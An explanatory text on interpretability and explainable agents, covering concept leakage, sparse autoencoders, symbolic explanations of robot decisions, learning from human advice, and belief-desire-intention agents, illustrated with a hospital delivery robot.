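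Leakage doesn't lower accuracy, so people notice it only if they look for it. The test in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, starting with the weakest. It then trains two classifiers to predict the answer from the first few concepts, one using their true values and the other using the network's scores. If "ceiling colour" has nothing to do with braking but the network's score for it predicts braking, the score must contain other information. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a measure of leakage based on information theory. It detected leakage trends in controlled synthetic experiments, but the researchers left tests on real-world data to later work.

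A model can have a low leakage score even when its concepts don't explain its answers. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs, with one training run each. The average excess information about the answer in the concept scores was 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.108 for a probabilistic version. A third design, based on an energy function, scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts.

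One remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before passing it to f, as in the "hard" models that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. Rounding makes 0.95 and 0.85 identical, but it also removes meaningful differences, such as that between damp and flooded, and it cannot help if the list of concepts is too short for the task. Some designs give f a side channel, an extra set of unnamed numbers computed from the input. *In Defense of Information Leakage* reports that accuracy can fall substantially without it. An explicit side channel seems preferable to hiding extra information in the score for "wet", because the engineer can at least measure how much of the braking depends on the channel.

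### Letting the network suggest the concepts

Both approaches so far need a list of words. An engineer without one might check what activates each unit, but a unit often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers explain this with the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network stores more concepts than it has units by representing them as overlapping directions in activation space.

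A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that tries to recover these directions. It rewrites an activation vector a as a long list z of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from the list:

z = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets weak or negative values to zero. Each column of the matrix W_dec is one feature's direction, so it is a candidate concept vector. Training minimises

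‖a − â‖² + α R(z)

where the first term is the reconstruction error, R(z) penalises lists with many or large values, and α sets how much the penalty counts. Some versions replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features.

An example with two units shows what the penalty does. Suppose the SAE has three features: "wet" with the direction (1, 0), "glare" with (0, 1) and "ramp" with (0.6, 0.8). The activation vector (1.2, 1.6) equals 2 times "ramp", and also 1.2 times "wet" plus 1.6 times "glare". Both descriptions reconstruct the vector perfectly, but the penalty favours "ramp" because it uses one feature instead of two. If the robot was looking at a wet, shiny floor, the SAE's description is wrong.

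Real SAEs are much larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. That is 32 features for every dimension of the activation vector. Nobody has to name the features in advance, and after training they are identified only by number.

### Naming the features

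No one can name 73,728 features by hand, so researchers usually have a language model do it. The model receives texts in which a feature is active and writes a short description of what they have in common. A language model can then score the description by using it to predict where else the feature will be active. *Methodological disaster zone* points out that the mathematics of SAEs doesn't guarantee that this process will work. It is an annotated song about interpretability research by a co-author of AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs did badly. A good score shows that a language model can use the description to identify the pattern, but people may still misunderstand it.

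Labels are most likely to be wrong when they are based only on the examples that activate a feature most strongly. For example, a feature might be active in 1,000 of the robot's frames. The 20 frames where it is most active all show freshly mopped floors, so the language model labels it "wet floor". Of the other 980 frames, 300 show wet floors and 680 show dry, polished floors that reflect the ceiling lights. The label fits all 20 frames it was based on but only 320 of the 1,000, so "shiny floor" would have been a better label.

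The mistake shows up in the feature's precision and recall. Precision is the share of the feature's active frames that fit the label, here 32%. Recall is the share of all frames fitting the label in which the feature is active. If the records contain 400 frames of wet floors, recall is 80%. Jørgensen and Hansen (2025), in *Steering LLMs?*, combine the two into one score when they match features with labels. They observe that a feature with one high and one low value probably stands for a broader or narrower category than the label, or for something close in meaning. To calculate either value, the engineer needs frames from the feature's whole range, including those where it is barely active or inactive.

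### Changing the concept

Even if a label fits every frame, the network may not use the feature when it brakes. Causal tests check whether it does by changing the concept inside the network and observing the behaviour.

One such test removes the concept by setting the feature to zero or to its average over many inputs. Another clamps the feature to a chosen value α. Jørgensen and Hansen calculate the new activation vector as

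a′ = â(z′) + (a − â(z))

where z′ is the original list z with that single feature set to α. The part in brackets is what the SAE failed to reconstruct. Adding it back ensures that nothing else changes. If the engineer raises "wet floor" in a frame of a dry corridor and the robot brakes, the feature can cause braking. If she lowers it in a frame with a puddle and a sign and the robot still brakes, something else is sufficient, perhaps the sign. She doesn't have to stage a corridor to find this out.

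A third test swaps values between two inputs. *Methodological disaster zone* illustrates it with a model that correctly answers 16 to 2 × (3 + 5) and 9 to 3 × (2 + 1). A researcher who suspects that certain activations hold the sum in brackets copies them from the second calculation into the first. If she is right, the model now answers 6, the result of 2 × 3. One success is weak evidence, but success across many pairs of calculations would be hard to explain otherwise.

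These interventions put the network into states that differ from those it reaches on real inputs, so its reaction may show what it can be made to do rather than what it normally does. A large network also contains so many directions that a powerful search will find one to match almost any idea, even when its weights are random. *Methodological disaster zone* recommends testing a discovered concept on new kinds of cases, because structure found in random networks fails to generalize to them.

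### AxBench and its critics

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAEs with simpler methods on 500 concepts in language models. One task was detection, in which a method has to tell texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. A score of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect separation. The best simple method was hardly more than a subtraction:

v = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

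This difference in means scored 0.942, while SAE features chosen by their automatic labels scored 0.695. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the SAE feature that best separated the texts, the score rose to 0.917, closing nine-tenths of the gap. The SAEs had evidently found suitable features for most of the concepts, but the automatic labels matched the concepts to worse ones. The same labelled examples, however, are enough to compute the difference in means, which needs no SAE.

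The other task was steering. The model receives an instruction such as "Write a poem", and the method has to make it bring in a given concept such as baseball. A language model rates the result from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the concept, and the benchmark combines the ratings by their harmonic mean:

rating = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

A zero on any one part makes the whole rating zero, so even a beautiful poem gets a zero if it leaves out baseball. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average, compared with 0.165 for SAEs.

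Jørgensen and Hansen reply that the SAEs had bad labels and that better ones change the result. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They measured how often each feature was active in each post and looked for the tag it predicted best. They then steered Gemma 2 9B with the best-matching pairs of features and tags. On several forums, SAEs did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. Prompting still did better overall, and it also improved with the new labels, perhaps because one-word tags are easier to work with than the old descriptions.

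The reply shows that some SAE features can steer a model well. It is weaker evidence about the typical feature, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches and adjusted the steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench used one setting for all. When they tried 100 random features with the old automatic labels, the results were close to AxBench's low ones. The selected features steered better than random ones even with the old labels, so the improvement came partly from choosing better features and only partly from naming them better.

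They also object to using prompting as a benchmark, since developers train language models precisely to follow prompts. This matters for the hospital because the robot takes camera images as input and nobody can prompt it. A prompt also doesn't reveal which activations carry a concept. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves regard steering as "controlled damage" to the model, and consider it more useful to researchers for confirming a label than in products.

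A more general defence is that such rankings come too early. According to *Methodological disaster zone*, the interpretability researchers Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn hold that their field is still working out its goals and needs room to explore without fixed metrics. The paper replies that a field without benchmarks follows fashion, which leaves unusual ideas from small groups little chance of being heard. The two positions are partly compatible, because exploration can suggest that a feature means "wet floor" and measurement can then test whether it does.

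### Stable, complete, better than chance?

An SAE starts from random weights, so two SAEs trained on the same activations can end up with different features. If a "wet floor" feature appears in one run but not the next, it may reflect the SAE more than the robot. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of the language model GPT-2, using the same data and settings but different random starts. They counted a feature as reappearing if another SAE had a feature whose direction was within about 45 degrees of it, which is close in a space with hundreds of dimensions. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but many features reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none.

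Gerasimov and colleagues found that switching off unstable features harmed the SAE's reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than switching off stable ones. They switched off four times as many unstable features, to compensate for those features being active less often. The automatic labels for unstable features also tended to describe surface patterns. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of the labels for stable features.

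Gerasimov and colleagues partly defend even the unstable features. Together, these features cover nearly the same region of activation space in every run, but each run divides it differently, much as a surveyor could describe the same field with axes pointing north and east or northeast and southeast. Two engineers naming features from different runs would still end up with different words. To avoid this, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs and built a new SAE from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal SAE.

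Two features can share a stable direction and still respond to different things. An SAE's encoder determines when a feature is active, while its decoder determines the direction the feature adds. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) therefore uses a stricter measure, which counts a feature as shared only if both the encoder and decoder parts match. This is closer to what the hospital needs, because two people who use "wet floor" for different frames don't mean the same thing by it.

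Completeness is harder to check, since nobody has a list of the concepts in a real network. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activation vectors from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. In their more realistic version, some directions were active in about 6% of cases and others only a few times in a million. All four types of SAE reproduced 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. The SAEs found almost only the most frequent directions. Real concepts aren't random directions that occur independently of one another, so these percentages may not carry over to real networks. The bias towards frequent patterns probably does carry over, because rare features contribute little to the reconstruction error. For the robot, ice at the ambulance entrance would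 be a rare pattern that the supervisor would want to know about.

Korznikov and colleagues then compared fully trained SAEs on real language models with SAEs in which they held one part at or near random values.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising known concepts from single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
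| Targeted changes to the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The second row is the most troubling for naming, because it means that a high label score is no evidence that training discovered the concept. The last row raises the same doubt about causal tests. However, one of the partly random designs is less random than it sounds. It keeps each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start, so the learned part of a direction can be up to three-quarters as long as the random part. The comparison shows that these four measures can't establish whether trained features are meaningful, not that the features are meaningless. A researcher who claims to have found a concept should therefore report how a partly random SAE does on the same test.

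If no SAE feature fits "ice", the robot's network may have no such concept, or the SAE may have missed it. *Methodological disaster zone* notes that the only way to find out with SAEs is to change the settings and train another one, and estimates that reproducing one public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2 would cost over $200,000 in computing alone. The engineer can get an answer more cheaply by photographing thirty icy floors and training a linear classifier on the network's activations.

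## How can an agent explain itself and take advice in its user's words?

An engineer can use a classifier trained on thirty photographs to check whether the robot's activations distinguish icy floors from others. The robot's supervisor wants to know why it slowed down when it could have driven on, and she will later want to keep it away from the maternity ward at night. For this, she and the robot need words for actions and for what must be true before an action works, as well as for what a camera frame shows.

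Kambhampati and colleagues propose adding a symbolic model of the task, written in the supervisor's concepts. The robot still chooses its actions with its own network, and the system uses the symbolic model only to explain decisions and interpret advice. In *Leveraging PDDL to Make Inscrutable Agents Interpretable*, Sreedharan and Kambhampati grant that a concept bottleneck model guarantees that the network uses the named concepts, but they object that its list of words limits its performance. The symbolic interface avoids this limit, but it may misdescribe the network that chooses the actions.

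The symbolic model is usually written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, where each action has preconditions, which must hold before the action can work, and effects. "Drive at full speed" might have the precondition "floor dry" and the effect "at the end of the corridor".

The interface also has to keep track of what the supervisor expects of the robot. If she believes it can go down a wet corridor at full speed, she will be puzzled when it slows down, and she may order it to hurry. An explanation should change her model of the robot until it matches the robot's own model on that point. Kambhampati and colleagues call this model reconciliation. It works only if both sides understand the words, so they add vocabulary reconciliation. This covers adding a word to the system, teaching one to the person, and correcting a word that the two apply differently, such as when the supervisor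 calls a damp floor "wet" but the robot's classifier doesn't label it that way.

### Collecting and grounding the words

Someone first has to draw up the list of concepts. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest asking users and developers, searching documents about the domain, or, for everyday scenes, running existing software that recognises common objects and the relations between them. Since this takes work, they propose sharing the results, so that many robots could use one database of hospital concepts. Actions may need names too, because a robot arm moves through a series of joint angles, while people think of "picking up the tray". Sreedharan and Kambhampati propose having users label recorded movements with such names.

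To ground each word, the user then sorts example states into those where the concept holds and those where it doesn't, and the system trains a yes-or-no classifier on them. For a word like "door", paid online workers can provide the labels, because people mostly agree on what a door is. For "sterile area", the hospital's own staff would have to supply the examples, since the classifier should match their use of the term.

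A classifier that is right 99% of the time mislabels about five frames in 500. If a method rejects an explanation whenever a single frame contradicts it, any one of those five errors could make it reject the correct explanation.

The list will also have gaps, which the system has to detect. When it is looking for an explanation, it can check whether any of its words fit the facts. Gaps are harder to detect when the system interprets something non-verbal, such as a demonstration, because some combination of known words will usually fit well enough. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore advise that the system always keep some uncertainty about what the person meant.

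### "Why not drive at full speed?"

*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that deals with all of these problems for one kind of question, which is why the agent followed one plan and not another. The user proposes the alternative plan, called the foil. The system needs a simulator, or some other internal model of the task, to try out the foil, but people don't need to be able to read that model. It checks whether the foil fails at some step or does worse overall than the agent's plan. If the foil does just as well, the agent can switch to it.

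Suppose the supervisor asks why the robot drove slowly through corridor B at noon instead of at full speed. In the simulator, the robot skids into the wall at full speed. The hospital's list contains the concepts "floor dry", "corridor empty", "no load", "lights on" and "door open". When the robot skidded, the lights were on and the door was open, but the floor was wet, people were in the corridor and the robot was carrying linen. The missing precondition could therefore be "floor dry", "corridor empty" or "no load".

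The system now takes random walks through the simulator, starting from states in the plan or the foil, and looks for states in which driving at full speed works. In the first such state, the floor is dry and the corridor is empty, but the robot is carrying linen, so the system rules out "no load" as a precondition. In the second, a nurse is walking down the corridor, so it rules out "corridor empty". It keeps sampling up to a fixed limit, and if "floor dry" is still a candidate then, it tells the supervisor, "The robot could not drive at full speed because the floor was not dry." The system names only one missing precondition even if there are several, because research on how people explain things to one another supports short, selective explanations.

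The walks stay near the plan and the foil, so the answer may hold only there. Sreedharan and Kambhampati illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which an explorer dies if he touches a skull without a sword. Across the whole game, the precondition for moving left is "not next to a skull, or has a sword". The first screen contains no sword, so an explanation learned there would include only "not next to a skull". "Floor dry" might likewise be wrong in a new wing with rubber flooring.

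If a later walk finds the robot driving safely at full speed on a wet floor, no candidate is left, and the system reports that its vocabulary is incomplete. But the system can fail to detect a missing concept. Suppose the robot skids on floor polish, which isn't on the list, and every wet floor in the simulator has also just been polished. "Floor dry" then remains a candidate after every sample, and the system gives the wrong answer without warning.

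### How sure is the explanation?

With imperfect classifiers, the system can't drop a candidate after one contrary sample. It assigns each candidate a probability and updates it. Write q for the current probability that a concept is a precondition, and r for the share of all states in which the concept holds. Leaving classifier errors aside, if the action works in a sampled state and the concept holds there, the new probability is

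q′ = q / (q + r(1 − q))

Suppose q starts at 0.5 and "floor dry" holds in ten successful samples in a row. If floors are dry in 80% of all states, q rises to 0.90. If they are dry in 99%, q rises only to 0.53, because ten dry floors would be likely anyway. When the classifier reports that the concept is absent from a successful state, q falls by an amount that depends on how often the classifier is wrong. The system drops a candidate once its probability is very low, and it can withhold any explanation whose confidence is below a set threshold.

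When the foil works but costs too much, the system looks for lower limits on the cost of its steps. For an action a and a set of concepts K, it computes

C(K, a) = the lowest cost of a in any state where all the concepts in K hold

Suppose the robot took a 12-minute route to the pharmacy and the supervisor would have sent it through corridor B. In the samples, crossing B with a wet floor takes at least 9 minutes, and using the lift during visiting hours takes at least 5. The system can therefore answer that her route would take at least 14 minutes, longer than the robot's. To build this answer, it starts with at most one concept per step and allows more until the minimum times add up to more than the agent's own plan takes. If it reaches the end of the list first, it again reports that words are missing. Since the minimums come from samples, a faster case may exist that was not sampled.

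### Games, puzzles and a hundred students

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the search on Montezuma's Revenge and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. For Montezuma's Revenge, the system worked from the 256 bytes of the game's memory, which mean nothing to a player. The researchers wrote ten concepts for each of two screens, such as "skull on left", and four foils. They changed Sokoban so that the player had to turn on a switch before pushing the box, or so that certain pushes carried a penalty of 10 instead of 1. The Sokoban concepts came from students who had tried the game but knew nothing about the research. Six students supplied 25 concepts for one version, of which the researchers used 18, and seven supplied 38 for another, of which they used 32. The classifiers averaged more than 99% accuracy.

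The search found the expected answer in every case. Its confidence was above 0.99 for the cost explanations but only about 0.5 for the three foils on the first screen of Montezuma's Revenge, because the missing preconditions, such as "not on rope", hold in most states anyway. The search chose these preconditions because it had ruled out every other candidate. With a threshold of 0.6, a user would have received none of these three correct answers. In these tests the list always contained the concept that the answer needed, so the results don't show how reliably the system detects that a concept is missing.

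Sreedharan and colleagues also treated the concepts as independent in their calculations, so the confidence values are approximate. They saw that many of the students' concepts were correlated and that some described the same thing.

A user study with 100 students had two parts. In the first, 40 students each saw a plan, a foil and two explanations, and chose the more useful explanation. One explanation used the concepts, while the other only pointed out the failing action or listed the cost of each step. For failed actions, 19 of 20 students preferred the explanation with concepts. For costs, the paper reports 16 of 20 in its main results but 14 of 20 in its appendix. The difference matters because, if students chose at random, 14 or more of 20 would prefer the concepts about 6% of the time, but 16 or more would do so less than 1% of the time. Students rated the completeness of the explanations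 they had chosen at about 3.5 out of 5 for failed actions and 3.2 for costs.

In the second part, students played the Sokoban version with the switch, without knowing that they had to turn it on. Whenever they attempted an impossible action, they had to start again and saw an explanation. One group read which precondition was missing. The other saw a trained agent's saliency map, whose highlighted area included the switch. The results below exclude 12 students who didn't report looking at the explanations.

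| Explanation | Students | Average time to finish | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | 23 | 44 seconds | 36 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134 seconds | 53 |

Both differences were statistically significant. They support the claim that a sentence can teach a rule faster than a highlighted picture, at least for a rule as easy to state as "the switch must be on". But the students were learning how the game works, and nobody tested whether they understood why an agent had made a decision.

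### A justification or a cause

That gap is the main objection to the approach. The simulator shows that a robot driving at full speed on a wet floor would skid, but the network may still have slowed it down because of the yellow sign. "The floor was not dry" would then be a good reason for slowing down but not the robot's reason. The supervisor would probably be satisfied with it anyway, because it uses her words and matches what she already believed. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that explanations built from a user's concepts could easily reinforce the user's confirmation bias.

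Part of their answer is the confidence measure, which keeps the system from presenting a guess as a fact. But the measure only protects the supervisor from errors about the task. Even if the system were 99% sure that full speed requires a dry floor, the supervisor would learn nothing from that about what the network responded to.

Sreedharan and Kambhampati address the objection more directly by distinguishing two kinds of explanation. A preference account explains why one decision is better than another, whereas a process account explains how the agent arrived at its decision. They consider explanations built after the decision particularly well suited to preference accounts, which can be correct however the agent decided. A preference account may be all the supervisor needs when she is planning tomorrow's routes with the robot, but she needs a process account to investigate an accident.

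A preference account can also serve as a process account if the agent reasons correctly from its internal model. *Bridging the Gap* assumes this and acknowledges that users may place undeserved trust in an agent that doesn't. The assumption suits a planner that searches through a simulator for the best route. It is doubtful for the delivery robot, which learned its policy by trial and error and may never use a model at all. Sreedharan and Kambhampati suggest changing the named concept in the current state to see whether the agent chooses a different action, or training the concept classifiers on the network's own activations. In the hospital, an engineer could dry the floor, leave the sign standing and send the robot through again. If it still slows down, the explanation has failed as a process account, even though wet floors are slippery.

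### From object names to image regions

Advice goes in the opposite direction, from the person's words into the network. The simplest advice during training is a verdict of "good" or "bad" on an action, without a reason. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) presents EXPAND, a system that lets the trainer add the reason. The trainer watches a replay of the agent, judges its actions and indicates which objects matter. Object detection and tracking software outlines the objects beforehand, so the trainer mostly deselects the irrelevant ones.

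EXPAND then makes several copies of the frame in which everything outside the selected regions is blurred to different degrees. The network estimates, for each action a in a state s, the total reward Q(s, a) that will follow. Training penalises the average difference between the estimates for the original frame and for its blurred copies f(s):

average of |Q(s, a) − Q(f(s), a)|

It also penalises the network for ranking an action marked "bad" at the top, or for not ranking one marked "good" there, in both original and blurred frames. If the hospital supervisor marked braking as good and selected the puddle but not the yellow sign, the network would learn that the details of the sign shouldn't affect its decision. But a blurred sign is still a yellow patch, so the network might keep using it. Guan and colleagues mention manipulating the objects themselves as a next step.

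The researchers tested EXPAND on a simple taxi game and four Atari games, mostly with a program in place of the human trainer. In the taxi game and in Pong, EXPAND reached near-optimal play with 35% less experience and feedback than methods that used verdicts alone. In the driving game Enduro, it took 80,000 samples to reach a score that took one such method 120,000. In Montezuma's Revenge, it did no better than verdicts alone. Blurring whole frames, regardless of what the trainer had selected, didn't help and in some games made learning worse, so the benefit came from the information about which objects mattered.

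Human trainers took part only in Enduro, with at most 30 minutes of interaction and three runs per method. They gave an average of 2,026 verdicts when they also gave explanations and 2,405 when they didn't, so selecting objects took them little time. EXPAND still learned considerably better, despite having fewer verdicts. The method can only convey advice about things that a detector can outline, such as a puddle, which excludes concepts like visiting hours.

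### What did the demonstration mean?

People also teach robots by demonstration, but a correct demonstration can be ambiguous. *Learning from Ambiguous Demonstrations with Self-Explanation Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Zha, Guan and Kambhampati, 2021) gives the example of a person who steers a robot arm to push a ring into a blue area on the left and a block into a yellow area on the right. The robot can't tell whether the colours or the positions matter. If the colours swap places in the next round, the two readings require opposite actions.

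Their system, SERLfD, starts from a list of statements that roboticists have provided for the domain, such as "block at yellow" and "block at right". A classifier for each statement i outputs pᵢ = 1 if it is true and −1 if it is false. A second network assigns each statement a weight uᵢ for its relevance in the current state. The system adds these up,

h = u₁p₁ + u₂p₂ + … + uₙpₙ

and gives the robot a bonus equal to the increase in h from one step to the next, on top of the reward for completing the task. The weights come from comparing successes with failures. The second network trains on stored attempts of both kinds, including the demonstrations, and learns weights that help to tell them apart.

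For example, suppose that "block at yellow" has a fixed weight of 0.6 and "block at right" a fixed weight of 0.1. At the start both statements are false, so h is −0.7. If yellow is on the right and the robot pushes the block there, h rises to 0.7 and the robot earns a bonus of 1.4. If the colours have swapped and the robot still pushes the block to the right, h rises only to −0.5 and the bonus is 0.2. The robot soon has much more reason to push the block to yellow than to the right.

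Zha and colleagues ran three simulated tasks with a robot arm and a version of Pacman. Agents with the extra network generally learned more stably and scored higher than the same agents without it, based on three runs per method. The network made less difference on the easiest arm task. Giving the agent the weights as extra input helped more than the bonus alone. The weights were higher for colours than for positions, as the person had intended. Once the block was in place and only one area remained free, one agent gave more weight to the ring's position and another to its colour. Either was enough by then, so the weights show what an agent found useful, which may differ from what the teacher had in mind.

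SERLfD depends on the right statements being on the list. A nurse might steer the delivery robot around the maternity ward at night because babies are sleeping. If the list includes the ward but not the time of day, the robot may learn to avoid the ward at all hours. Zha and colleagues also relied on near-perfect object tracking, which is available in a simulator but not in a real corridor.

### Adding words while the system is in use

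*Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) presents PRESCA, a system that lets users add a missing concept themselves. Users state preferences of the form "avoid any state where this concept holds". If PRESCA doesn't already have the concept, it has to learn a classifier for it, and finding examples takes the most effort. A robot that spends 1% of its time in the laundry room would have to show the supervisor about 100 random frames for each one taken there.

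PRESCA reduces this effort by asking how the new concept relates to a known one. The supervisor might explain that the robot has to be in the laundry room to pick up linen. If the system already has a classifier for "carrying linen", it can find the moments when that concept changes from false to true. The frames just before those moments probably show the laundry room, as do frames within a few actions of them, because a robot rarely leaves a room in one step. The supervisor confirms or corrects these guesses, and the system trains a classifier on her answers. It then retrains the policy to avoid the room and keeps the new word for later users.

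The method is more complicated when the known concept has several possible causes. In Soni and colleagues' Minecraft-like game, the agent can make a ladder from planks or repair a broken one found in a storage area that the user wants it to avoid, so only the broken ladder shows that the agent has been there. Soni and colleagues report that PRESCA aligned the agent with the user's preference in this game. The user needs to know how the task works, because an incorrect causal link would make the system select the wrong frames.

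In PRESCA, the user decides which word is missing, but a failed search like that of Sreedharan and colleagues shows only that the system lacks a word. Asking the user for more concepts in general may produce many irrelevant answers, so Sreedharan and colleagues suggest highlighting the part of the scene that matters to the decision and asking the user to name it. The search can then test the new word like any other. A language model could also propose words, and the simulator would filter out many of the bad ones. Zha and colleagues see a role for language models in robot learning but caution that these models have difficulty identifying which factors are causally important.

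Sometimes the robot's list already includes the right word, but the robot has too little information about it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that compares a person's demonstrations and looks for features that vary widely among them, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they are paying attention to it. If a nurse always keeps the same distance from beds but passes doors at varying distances, the robot has learned little about doors. The robot then names the feature in a sentence and asks for demonstrations that address it. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, these requests helped the robot recover what people wanted better than random requests or passive data collection did. The user study compared a request that named the feature with a bare request and with one that followed a display of the robot's behaviour. By design, the request that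 named a feature always named the right one, so the study measured how well people respond to a correct explanation, but not what happens when the robot asks about the wrong feature.

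## How does a belief-desire-intention layer work on top of machine learning?

In a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, a program written in symbols makes the decisions, whereas a symbolic interface only explains a neural network's decisions and passes on advice. Neural networks can still handle some tasks in a BDI agent, such as recognising a wet floor in a camera image. If the delivery robot were a BDI agent, the supervisor could look in the robot's memory to find out why it slowed down. The memory would contain the entry "the floor of corridor B is wet" and the plan that this entry triggered.

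*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025), a survey, traces the belief-desire-intention model to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who viewed people as planning agents. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true about the world, and they can be incomplete or wrong. Desires are the states it aims for, and they may conflict with one another. Intentions are the desires it has committed to pursuing, and these have to be consistent. The terms come from everyday psychology, but in software they name data structures. A belief is a database entry, and an intention is a plan the program has started to carry out.

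### From percept to action

A BDI agent repeats a fixed cycle. Write P for its percepts (the latest sensor reports), B for its beliefs, D for its desires, I for its intentions and π for the plan it will follow:

B ← revise(B, P)

D ← options(B, I)

I ← filter(B, D, I)

π ← plan(B, I)

Suppose a wet-floor detector reports that corridor B is wet, but the robot has a stored belief, from a cleaner's message an hour ago, that it is dry. The revision step has to choose between them. If it keeps the detector's report, the next step generates the options: drive through B slowly, take the long way round, or wait for the floor to dry. The filter then removes options that the robot can't achieve or that conflict with its existing commitments. If the linen has to arrive in ten minutes, the filter removes waiting. To act on the intention that remains, the agent in most BDI systems selects a sequence of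 actions that a programmer wrote in advance. It carries out a step, and the cycle starts again with new percepts.

AgentSpeak is a programming language for such agents, and Jason is an extended version of it with an interpreter. Each plan has a triggering event, a context that must hold, and a body that lists what to do. For the robot, a programmer might write:

```
// Ordinary code outside the agent delivers the percept floor(b, wet)
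// whenever the detector's score for corridor b exceeds 0.5.

+floor(C, wet)               // event: a new belief that C's floor is wet
   : position(C)             // context: the robot is in C
   <- !cross_slowly(C).      // body: adopt the goal of crossing C slowly

+!cross_slowly(C)            // event: a new goal
   : not emergency           // context: no emergency that the robot knows of
   <- set_speed(0.4);        // action: slow the wheels
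      .send(robot2, tell, floor(C, wet)).   // tell the second robot

-floor(C, wet)               // event: the belief has disappeared
   : position(C)
   <- set_speed(1.2).        // action: return to normal speed
```

Here "floor" is a predicate, a word with slots to fill. The capital C is a variable, so the same plans work in every corridor.

Jason's standard belief update is much simpler than the revision step in the cycle. *Using Conceptual Spaces for Belief Update in Multi-Agent Systems* (Brezolin, Fiorini and colleagues, 2015) describes how Jason adds any percept that is not yet among the beliefs and deletes any belief that came from perception but is missing from the latest percepts. If the detector missed the puddle in a single frame, Jason would delete the belief, and the third plan would speed the robot up in the middle of the puddle. The programmer could prevent this by having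 Jason delete the belief only after several frames without a detection.

### A belief that is usually false

The first plan treats floor(b, wet) as a fact, even though it comes from a detector that makes mistakes. Suppose the detector fires on 90% of wet floors and on 10% of dry ones, and 5% of the floors the robot meets are wet. Out of 1,000 floors, 50 are wet, and the detector fires on 45 of them. It also fires on 95 of the 950 dry floors. The chance that a floor is wet when the detector fires is therefore

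P(wet | fires) = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

So about two-thirds of the wet-floor beliefs are false, although the detector classifies 90% of all floors correctly. The detector is much more reliable when it doesn't fire, since only 5 of those 860 floors are wet.

The programmer can raise the threshold at which the detector's score becomes a belief. If a stricter threshold caught 60% of wet floors and gave false alarms on only 1% of dry ones, about 76% of the robot's wet-floor beliefs would be true. But the robot would drive at full speed onto 20 of the 50 wet floors instead of 5.

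The better threshold depends on what the robot does with the belief. Slowing down on a 32% chance makes sense if speeding across a wet floor is more than about twice as bad as slowing down on a dry one. Calling a cleaner on the same evidence would waste about two trips in three. A single threshold can't suit both plans, so the programmer might attach the detector's confidence to the belief, as in `floor(b, wet)[confidence(0.9)]`, and give each plan its own minimum confidence.

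However, the number in the label can mislead. Suppose the engineers trained the detector on photos, half of which showed wet floors. When the detector reports a wet floor in those photos, it is right 90% of the time, so a score of 0.9 would be accurate. In the hospital, where one floor in twenty is wet, the same report supports a probability of only 0.32. Neural networks can also be overconfident on data like their training data. Agiollo and Omicini therefore recommend research on probabilistic logic and paraconsistent logic for beliefs that come from learned components.

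A probabilistic logic attaches a probability to each statement and calculates with it. If the detector fires on two independent looks at the same floor, the probability of a wet floor rises from 0.32 to 0.81. But two consecutive frames of the same glare are far from independent, and a program that treats them as independent will soon be almost certain of a puddle that isn't there. Paraconsistent logic deals with contradictions. In classical logic, any statement follows from "the floor is wet and the floor is not wet", so one unresolved conflict between the detector and the cleaner's message would make the whole set of beliefs useless. A paraconsistent logic can contain both statements without this result, though the robot would still need a rule for how fast to drive.

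The robot's remaining option is to abstain. It forms no belief about the floor, and either does something that is safe in both cases or asks a person.

### Classifiers under a symbolic program

Bordini, El Fallah Seghrouchni and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Programming in the Cognitive Era*, distinguish two ways of adding machine learning to a BDI agent. The learned component can be a separate service that the agent calls, or it can replace part of the agent's reasoning cycle. With a separate service, the developer writes the code that turns its output into beliefs. In the robot's case, that code contains the 0.5 threshold, so reading the plans would not reveal it.

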